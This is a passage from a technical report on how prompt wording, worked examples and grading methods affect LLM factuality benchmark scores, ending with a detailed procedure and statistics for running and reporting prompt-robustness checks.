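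Sclar and colleagues also found that the effect of formatting depended on the scoring method. When a reply had to begin with the expected answer to count as correct, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least five points. That share fell to 11% when they checked whether the model gave the right option the highest probability.

### Estimating many scores from a few runs

Testing 100 prompts on every question costs 100 times as much as testing one. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a cheaper method called PromptEval. It has four steps:

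1. Pick a small, balanced sample of prompt and question pairs. Each new pair uses the prompt with the fewest runs so far, together with the least-used question that this prompt hasn't yet been paired with.
2. Run the model on these pairs and grade each reply as right or wrong.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts the grade for every other pair.
4. Estimate each prompt's score by combining its observed grades with the predictions for its remaining questions.

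The simplest version of step 3 is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ measures how well prompt i works and βⱼ how hard question j is. Other versions estimate θᵢ from features of the prompt, such as its punctuation or a numerical representation of its meaning, so that similar prompts share information.

Suppose a prompt is run on ten questions from a 100-question test and seven answers are right. If the model predicts an average 60% chance of success on the other 90, the prompt's estimated score is (7 + 54) / 100, or 61%. In the distribution of estimates for all prompts, the median describes a typical prompt, the 5th percentile what an unskilled user might get, and the 95th percentile what an expert might get.

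Polo and colleagues checked these estimates against complete results, including those for 15 open-weight models, each tested with 100 prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. PromptEval was more accurate than a simple average of the sampled grades. They report accurate estimates for all 100 prompts with the same amount of work as two to four ordinary evaluations. Estimating the median often took only 200 graded replies per task, but estimating the extremes took more. PromptEval's advantage over simple averaging shrank when they kept only a fifth of the prompts.

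They also prove that the estimates approach the true distribution as the numbers of prompts and questions grow. The proof assumes, among other things, that the formula in step 3 is correct. Under that formula, a prompt with a higher θ improves the chance of success on every question. This is doubtful for factual questions, since an example about a film's release year may help with other release years but not with actors' professions. The estimated averages could still be good, but the evidence for that is the checks against complete results, not the proof. The method also gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same grade, so a single run can't separate H from M.

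On MMLU as a whole, the choice of prompt made fairly little difference, and Llama 3 70B Instruct came first regardless of the prompt. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst prompt was about 10 points for most models. Part of this gap can arise by chance. Suppose a subject has 250 questions, and a model answers 50 of them correctly with only half of the prompts, chosen at random for each question. The best of 100 prompts would then beat the worst by about 7 points on average, even though all the prompts are equally good. The gap is therefore a poor summary when there are many prompts.

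### The case that scoring creates the spread

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested four open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompts for each.

They compared two kinds of scoring. The conventional kind depended on the benchmark: it compared the probabilities of the answer options, counted the words that a reply shared with the reference, or extracted a mathematical answer with fixed rules. In the other kind, Gemini 2.0 Flash saw the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decided whether the two answers matched. The table shows how similarly different prompts ranked the models, as an average correlation in which 1 means an identical order:

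| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scoring | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | – | 0.81 |

Under conventional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, which is what random guessing would earn with four options, to 90%. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the model grader. The paper reports a range of 17 points under the model grader, but 12 scores with such a small standard deviation can't be that far apart. The range was probably 1.7 points.

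MATH was stable under both methods because its rules simplify expressions and check whether they are equivalent, so fixed rules can work well if they accept different ways of writing the same answer.

Hua and colleagues also tested two older models to see whether newer ones had become more robust. For Llama 2 7B Chat, switching to the model grader cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. They conclude that the instability had always been an artefact of scoring. This is good evidence against the most extreme early figures, though the rankings on GPQA Diamond still depended considerably on the prompt.

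Their results with human graders were more mixed. Three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. Across the benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same grade under every prompt, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that prompts matter little. But the other 27% changed between right and wrong, and on GPQA Diamond 48% did. As in the research on prompt multiplicity, average scores were stable even though individual answers changed.

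On SimpleQA, a higher share of questions, 88%, got the same grade. That share includes questions that GPT-4.1 mini got wrong every time, so it could be high even if few right answers were stable.

### Graders have prompts too

A model grader's verdicts may depend on how its own instructions are worded. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested this in *JudgeSense*, a direct response to Hua and colleagues. In one of their four tasks, 25 graders judged whether statements from TruthfulQA were true, using differently worded instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The researchers ran each instruction twice to subtract the grader's ordinary inconsistency from the effect of rewording.

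On this task, rewording the graders' instructions lowered the share of matching verdicts by an average of 5.7 percentage points beyond what repetition alone would cause. The loss ranged from about 1 point for the steadiest graders to 14 for Magistral Small. The effect was 18 points when graders rated summaries on a five-point scale. No independent reviewer checked that both versions of each instruction call for the same judgement, so some of the loss may reflect a difference in meaning.

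The 5.7-point figure probably overstates the problem for a benchmark like SimpleQA. The graders in this test had to know whether a statement was true, while a SimpleQA grader only has to compare a reply with a reference answer. Evaluators also normally keep the grader's instructions fixed when they change the tested model's prompt, so the grader's sensitivity to the wording of its instructions can't create a difference between prompts. Its mistakes still can if it grades some styles of reply less accurately than others.

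Grader wording matters more when researchers compare results from studies that used different grading instructions. Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade open-ended replies from four similarly capable models, using 100 versions of the grading instructions. The models' ranking changed under 36% of the versions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent instructions on ten questions. GPT-4o mini preferred the same response under both instructions on eight questions and GPT-4.1 mini did so on seven, but ten questions are too few to estimate a rate.

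### Has sensitivity fallen?

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, still describes prompt sensitivity as well documented. But one of its most striking figures, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompt, is for Llama 2 70B Chat, a 2023 model.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. They changed the questions in four ways: with typos and spacing errors, with extra characters at the start or end, with added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and with paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, under the most harmful change of each kind:

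| Model | Typos, spacing | Extra characters | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so the typical effect is smaller. The paraphrase results mostly agree with Hua and colleagues' findings. Seven of the eight models tested lost at most 1.2 points, and only GPT-5 lost more. Typos lowered the scores of every model, including the strongest. Romanou and colleagues asked for only the letter of the answer, so some of the losses could still come from correct answers given in the wrong format.

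They report that a single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases, and that prompt changes accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's grades. The second figure is hard to compare across models because it depends on accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions correctly with half of the prompts and incorrectly with the other half, and always get the same grade on the rest. If their accuracies are 50% and 90%, prompts account for 10% of the variance for the first model and 28% for the second, even though their grades change equally often. The second figure also includes random variation between runs, since each prompt was run only once.

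Other recent results don't show a simple trend either. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested graders on factual statements and found that rewording lowered agreement by 1.6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 10 points for an older Gemini Flash model. They don't draw conclusions about newer models in general, because the newer and older models also differ in size, developer and training. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared 50 open-weight models and likewise found that several factors affect sensitivity.

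Paraphrasing a prompt now seems to have little effect on the average accuracy of most chat models, if the scoring accepts different forms of the same answer. It is less clear that the models themselves have become more robust. The studies use different prompts, tasks and scoring methods, so their results can't be compared directly over time, and better scoring explains at least some of the apparent improvement.

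### What better grading cannot repair

A model grader can recognise a right answer in an unusual form, but it can't turn a wrong answer into an abstention. For factual questions, better grading may even reveal a larger difference between prompts. In this constructed example, a model answers 100 questions under two prompts. Under prompt 1, it writes eight of its right answers in a form that strict matching rejects:

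| Scoring | Prompt | A | H | M | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matching | 1 | 32 | 23 | 45 | 9 |
| Strict matching | 2 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Model grader | 1 | 40 | 15 | 45 | 25 |
| Model grader | 2 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 15 |

With the model grader, the accuracy gap between prompts shrinks from 13 points to 5, but the gap in wrong answers grows from 7 points to 15, and prompt 1 becomes the better choice at λ = 1. Accuracy alone would suggest that prompt sensitivity had fallen.

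Hua and colleagues could not have detected a change like this on SimpleQA. They report how accuracy varied but not H or M, and their human graders marked every answer as either right or wrong. Their SimpleQA prompts also gave the model little reason to change how often it abstained. Eleven of the 12 prompts put a sentence of encouragement before the question, such as "channel your inner detective", and the other added nothing. None contained an example or mentioned saying "I don't know".

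Prompts that change how willing a model is to answer have had large effects on the hallucination rate (H), even with flexible grading. Rigid answer matching can't explain the effect of the in-domain example in Head-to-Tail, where ChatGPT graded the answers, or of the helpful instruction on TruthfulQA, where people graded them.

A recent study of code suggests that the framing of a request can have a similar effect. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. A response counted as a hallucination if the model invented something to satisfy the request instead of pointing out the problem. The researchers wrapped each request in one of ten framings, including these four:

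| Framing | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| An example for internal documentation | 64% |
| Part of modernising a service | 63% |
| A quick question | 44% |
| A request from someone learning the language | 43% |

The hallucination rate was 21 percentage points higher with the documentation framing than with the two framings that had the lowest rates (95% interval: 8 to 34 points). Labels from the grader, Claude Opus 4.6, matched human labels on 94% of 138 sampled responses, so grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

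However, each request appeared in only one framing, so the rates come from different sets of 21 to 32 requests. The framings ranked in the same order after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for request type, but individual requests could still differ in difficulty. Dasu and colleagues also picked out the gap after seeing all ten rates, which tends to exaggerate it. A firmer test would put every request in every framing.

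The framings may also differ in meaning. A request to document a package implies that the package exists and that someone already uses it, while a learner's question implies less. A user could give the same kind of hint in a factual question by asking for a date to print in a brochure instead of asking whether the model knows the date. The code results don't show how large that effect would be for questions answered from memory.

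## How to run and report a prompt-robustness check

Researchers can test a score under other prompts only if they know which prompt produced it. In Haas and colleagues' test on SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 answered 50.9% of questions correctly and 43.7% wrongly, and abstained on 5.4%. In the test-time scaling study, GPT-5 was instructed to answer only when sure. It answered 41.4% of ordinary SimpleQA questions correctly and 14.9% wrongly, and abstained on 43.7%. At λ = 1, its score is 7.2 in the first test and 26.5 in the second. The instruction may not explain the whole gap, because the question sets and graders also differed, and perhaps the reasoning settings. Readers can't work out how much it explains, because Haas and colleagues' paper doesn't give the prompt used in their test.

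### What benchmarks disclose

The table compares three closed-book benchmarks. The third, FACTS Parametric, is part of a suite that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. It has 2,104 questions on topics that many users ask about, and its column summarizes the paper's description of the test.

| | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
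| Prompt for the tested model | Not stated | Full text, as a system prompt | Not stated |
| Worked examples | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Permission to abstain | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Reasoning effort | "Standard API parameters" | In some model names | Not stated |
| Grader | GPT-4.1, full instructions | Gemini 2.5 Flash, full instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, three grades per answer |
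| Penalty (λ) | None; F-score | 1 | None; accuracy |
| Results under a second prompt | None | None | None |

The papers on SimpleQA Verified and FACTS describe the grader in much more detail than the prompt for the tested model. Haas and colleagues even mark their changes to the original grading instructions in red. They have also released their evaluation code, which may supply some of the missing details about the prompt.

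Jackson and colleagues tell the model in the system prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. They don't tell it how much better, although the score uses a penalty of 1. They ran the full benchmark only once per model because scores had a standard deviation below 0.005 across ten repeats with a sample of models. That figure is probably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it less than half a point on the published scale. The repeats show that the score is stable under one prompt, but another prompt could still change it.

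Missing prompts matter more when models differ in how often they abstain. On FACTS Parametric, o3 has higher accuracy than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but GPT-5 has higher attempted accuracy (64.3% against 58.2%) because it abstained on 13.3% of questions and o3 on only 1.9%. These figures imply that H is about 41% for o3 and 31% for GPT-5, so o3 leads only if λ is below about 0.13. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini show a larger contrast. Gemini 2.5 Flash has higher accuracy (30.6% against 16.0%), but GPT-5 mini abstained on two-thirds of the questions and scores higher when λ is above about 0.3. A prompt that made GPT-5 mini abstain less often could change both its accuracy and its rank.

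Differences in prompts can also distort developers' comparisons of their own models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score. ChatGPT showed the same pattern when its prompt included an in-domain example. Readers can attribute the change to the new model only if both versions were tested with the same prompt and settings.

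Other settings are missing even more often than prompts. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. It was usually the maximum reply length or the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Where developers and outside evaluators both reported a result, the developers gave none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the researchers' software didn't process. But the basic settings for ordinary question-answering don't include the prompt, so a result that reports all of them may still not be reproducible.

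### What the guidance asks for

NIST, the US standards institute, released draft guidance on these choices, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several of its recommendations. The draft warns that prompt format can shift results in ways that the statistical analysis doesn't capture. It also discusses sensitivity analyses and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions alongside the averages.

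The researchers at Princeton want the draft to also call for running each task several times and reporting how scores change under equivalent wordings. They base this on tests of 14 models working as agents, in which accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025 but reliability improved only slightly. Agents carry out long tasks with tools, so the gap may differ in size for short factual questions.

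*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. It separates how to score models from how to prompt them, which evaluators often treat as one question. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but whether the prompt should be the same depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do.

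The International Network also asks evaluators to tune prompts on separate data, record every setting they tried, and preregister their work by writing down the planned experiments and analysis before testing the model. Preregistration is still rare. Reuel and colleagues found no link to a preregistered plan for any of the 635 benchmarks in their collection. They also list STREAM, an earlier reporting standard, among the frameworks that cover only part of what an evaluation report needs.

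None of this guidance includes a check for the effect of in-domain examples, so the procedure below combines that guidance with the experiments in earlier sections.

### Fix the main prompt and the claim

The evaluator should first write down the main prompt, the model version, the reasoning effort, the sampling settings, the grading instructions and the claim under test. The claim should be specific enough that results from another prompt could overturn it, such as "Model X scores higher than model Y at λ = 1" rather than "Model X is factual".

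The plan then lists the other prompts, each of which differs from the main one in a single feature. This design uses two examples throughout, so that a change in the kind of example isn't also a change in the number:

| Prompt | Examples | Instruction about abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Two general questions, both answered | Say "unsure" if you don't know |
| No examples | None, with the same layout | Same |
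| In-domain | One general and one in-domain question, both answered | Same |
| Abstention example | Two general questions, one answered "unsure" | Same |
| Abstention wording | Same as the main prompt | Answer only if more than 75% confident |
| Forced answer | Same as the main prompt, then same as the in-domain prompt | Always give a best guess |

For every row except the last, comparing it with the main prompt isolates one change. For the last row, the useful comparison is between the two forced runs, where willingness to answer should not affect the results. Some models will still decline to answer, and the evaluator should report how often.

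Changing one feature at a time can miss combined effects. In Zhou and colleagues' test, an unanswered example made a small model more cautious when it was the only example, but had almost no effect when paired with an answered one. A prompt that combines an in-domain example with an "unsure" example is therefore worth adding. It is also the closest to the in-domain prompt in Head-to-Tail.

A few questions about invented things can show whether a prompt encourages guessing. Rudd and colleagues suggest asking about a software vulnerability with a number from the year 2037. Such a vulnerability can't exist yet, so any description of it is made up. They also ask about real things the model should know, to measure needless abstention.

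### Draw several sets of examples

One in-domain example may be unusually helpful or unhelpful, and Head-to-Tail tried only one at a time. An evaluator could draw five examples at random for each question template and run the test once with each. The main prompt needs five draws of general examples for the same reason. Drawing at random also stops the evaluator from picking examples that happen to work well.

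The examples must come from outside the test set. Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified partly by removing near-duplicates from SimpleQA, and the removed questions are a convenient source of examples. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They kept one about Tipacoque and removed one about Motavita (founded in 1816), so the Motavita question can serve as an in-domain example for the Tipacoque one. Many questions have no similar removed question, so this check would cover only part of the benchmark.

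Those 119 questions could also turn a general prompt into an in-domain one by mistake. An evaluator who picked "general" examples at random from the original SimpleQA would sometimes pick a question about one municipality to go with a test question about another. Screening for similar questions prevents this.

An example can also give away an answer. If the example's answer is "French" and the test question asks for another country's official language, a model may just repeat "French". The evaluator should flag questions whose right answer appears in the prompt and report results with and without them.

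### Compare the same questions

The report should give A, H, M and attempted accuracy for every prompt, and the score at several penalties. It should also show how individual questions moved between grades. In this constructed example, a model answers the same 1,000 questions under the main prompt and the in-domain prompt:

| Main prompt | In-domain: correct | In-domain: wrong | In-domain: abstained | Total |
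|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 260 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Wrong | 30 | 150 | 20 | 200 |
| Abstained | 90 | 110 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 380 | 290 | 330 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 30% to 38%, a net gain of 80 questions, because 120 answers become correct and 40 stop being correct. The table also shows how the model did on questions it had previously abstained from, which the Head-to-Tail totals do not show. It attempted 200 of these and got 90 (45%) right. The other 30 new correct answers replaced errors.

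Each question contributes +1 to the change in accuracy if it becomes correct, −1 if it stops being correct, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the change is the standard deviation of these contributions divided by √n. If b questions become correct and c stop being correct, that works out as

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Here the standard error is √(120 + 40 − 80² / 1,000) / 1,000, or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 8.0-point gain, from 5.6 to 10.4 points.

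If an evaluator treated the two runs as independent samples, the standard error would be

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 1,000),

or about 2.1 points, and the interval would run from 3.9 to 12.1. That calculation includes the chance that one run got easier questions than the other, which can't happen when both runs use the same questions. For right-or-wrong grades on the same items, Rudd and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which also depends on the 120 and the 40. It compares the gap between them with √(b + c), and here the gap is 6.3 times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

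Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose a prompt raises accuracy from 30% to 32%, with 16% of the answers switching from correct to incorrect or the reverse. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator needs about 3,100 questions with pairing, or about 8,400 per prompt with independent samples.

The same approach works for penalty scores. The evaluator scores each question under both prompts, takes the difference, and divides the standard deviation of the differences by √n. A correct answer that becomes wrong loses 1 + λ points, and an abstention that becomes wrong loses λ. For the constructed example, this gives:

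| Penalty λ | Main prompt | In-domain | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 38.0 | +8.0 | 5.6 to 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 23.5 | +3.5 | 0.3 to 6.7 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 | −5.2 to 3.2 |
| 3 | −30.0 | −49.0 | −19.0 | −28.2 to −9.8 |

The in-domain prompt is clearly better with no penalty and clearly worse at λ = 3. At λ = 1, the data don't show which prompt is better, even though the gain in accuracy is far larger than we would expect from chance.

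### What the error bar leaves out

The 1.2-point standard error accounts for the choice of questions but assumes that they are independent. Questions that share a template often aren't, since an example that clarifies one release-year question probably clarifies the others. If the 1,000 questions come from 50 templates with 20 questions each, and the changes within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or 1.7, to about 2.1 points, which cancels the whole benefit of pairing. A simple remedy is to resample entire templates at random many times and measure how much the result varies.

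The figure also applies only to the examples tested. If the five in-domain draws raise accuracy by 8, 5, 9, 6 and 7 points, the report should give all five results as well as the average of 7. Five draws are too few to show how bad an unlucky example could be. Another NIST report, AI 800-3, fits statistical models that separate different sources of variation in benchmark scores, and tests them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. Such a statistical model could include a term for the set of examples.

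Some answers also change when the prompt stays the same. To measure this, the evaluator should run the main prompt twice and fill in the same table of grades. If 40 questions switch between correct and not correct on the repeat, then about 40 of the 160 switches between prompts are noise. The repeat is needed even at temperature zero, because the International Network notes that outputs still vary at that setting, for instance because of how a provider groups requests.

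The denominator of attempted accuracy changes between prompts, from 500 to 670 in the constructed example, so the formula above doesn't apply to it. Resampling the questions still works for this metric.

### A model results paragraph

The hypothetical example could be reported as follows. The forced-answer figures are also hypothetical, based on 70 answers becoming correct and 40 no longer being correct.

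> We tested Model X (June 2026 version, default reasoning effort) on 1,000 closed-book questions. We fixed the prompts, examples and analysis before the first run, and the appendix gives them in full. Replacing one of two general examples with an in-domain example raised accuracy from 30.0% to 38.0% (+8.0 points, 95% interval 5.6 to 10.4). It also raised the hallucination rate from 20.0% to 29.0% (+9.0, 6.4 to 11.6) and lowered the abstention rate from 50.0% to 33.0%. Attempted accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.7%. The in-domain prompt scored higher at λ = 0 and 0.5 and lower at λ = 3, with no clear difference at λ = 1. The model attempted 200 questions that it had abstained on with the general examples, and it answered 90 of them correctly. When we required an answer to every question, the in-domain example raised accuracy from 40.0% to 43.0% (+3.0, 1.0 to 5.0), so it also helped the model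 find some answers. Four other draws of in-domain examples raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The intervals treat questions as independent.

The last sentence matters because readers may otherwise assume the intervals cover every source of uncertainty. If the test set has templates, the evaluator should replace these intervals with the wider ones. When comparing models, the evaluator should add a sentence on whether their order held under each prompt and at each penalty, distinguishing clear reversals from gaps too small to measure.

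Models can rank differently on different metrics even when changing the prompt doesn't affect their order. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for both accuracy and net score, but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. A report that states "the ranking held" should therefore name the metric.

Alongside the paragraph, the evaluator should publish every question with its grade under each prompt, or at least the grades if the questions must stay private. Other researchers can then apply their own penalty. If the evaluator later corrects something, a dated list of changes shows readers which version they have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such a list. Its first entries, dated six days after publication, clarify which alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model.

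### Standard, best or average prompt

A benchmark usually needs one headline number, and the evaluator has to decide which prompt it comes from. Take two constructed models and four prompts:

| Accuracy | No examples | General | In-domain | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40% | 41% | 42% | 41% |
| Model Y | 36% | 38% | 48% | 34% |

If the standard prompt has no examples, X leads by 4 points. If each model gets its best prompt, Y leads by 6. If all four prompts count equally, X leads by 2. But if 60% of real requests resemble the in-domain prompt and the rest are spread evenly across the other three, Y leads by almost 2.

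A single standard prompt costs the least to run, is the easiest to reproduce, and lets readers compare results from different laboratories. But the scores depend on both what each model knows and how well it suits that prompt. The test-time scaling study avoided this by dropping an instruction that made two of its models overcautious, but its models then no longer shared the same prompt.

Using the best prompt for each model makes more sense when the aim is to estimate what a model can recall, but "best" needs a definition. A search for the highest accuracy will favour prompts that make a model guess, while a search for the highest score at λ = 3 will favour prompts that make it abstain. In the constructed run of 1,000 questions, the in-domain prompt scores higher only when λ is below about 0.9. Accuracy with forced answers is a better target if the aim is to measure knowledge alone.

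Choosing the highest-scoring prompt also inflates the result unless the evaluator chooses it using separate questions. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and for any two of them, one produces a right answer and the other a wrong one on 16% of questions. On 1,000 questions, the highest-scoring prompt will beat the true average by about 1.4 percentage points by chance. On 100 questions, it will beat it by more than 4. A developer that tries ten prompts on its own model but only one on a competitor's gives its own model this advantage.

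The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using a handful of questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score, though it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the shares. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 30%, a final set of 250 would give a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the full set. Someone choosing between a few fixed prompts could tune on 300 questions and keep 700 for the final score, which would reduce the standard error to 1.7 points. The report should still list every prompt the evaluator tried, including those that did badly.

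An average over prompts suits a developer who wants to predict performance in use, where people phrase questions in many ways and rarely supply examples. The weights are hard to choose, and in the example above they determine which model wins. Evaluators could base them on records of real requests, but those outside the developer seldom have access to such records. An average can also hide a prompt on which a model does very badly, so the report should also give the lowest score.

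A public factuality benchmark is probably most useful if it reports a headline score from a standard prompt alongside a robustness check. The standard prompt should allow abstention and, as Kalai and colleagues propose, state the penalty for wrong answers. Best-prompt scores can appear separately, labeled with what they measure.

### What the check costs

The full check takes 20 runs per model: five draws each for the main, in-domain and abstention-example prompts, one run each for the no-example prompt and the changed wording, two runs with forced answers, and one repeat run. With 1,000 questions, that is 20,000 answers to generate and grade. Grading each answer three times, as Cheng and colleagues do, would mean 60,000 grades. The check is affordable for most models because the answers are short, but it can be expensive for a model that reasons at length before each answer.

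The International Network does not specify which steps an evaluator with little money should keep. To test whether an in-domain example helps a model or just makes it answer more often, seven runs cover the essentials: the main prompt twice, three in-domain draws, and a forced-answer run with each of the two prompts. Asking fewer questions instead saves as much money but widens every interval. PromptEval can estimate average accuracy over many more prompts for the same money, though it would need changes to track wrong answers and abstentions separately.

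A trial on 20 or 30 questions before the full run takes very little time. It can show that a model ignores the word "unsure", that the grader rejects a correct format, or that a forced-answer prompt still produces refusals. Any fix should go into the plan before the full run, and the trial questions should stay out of the final results.
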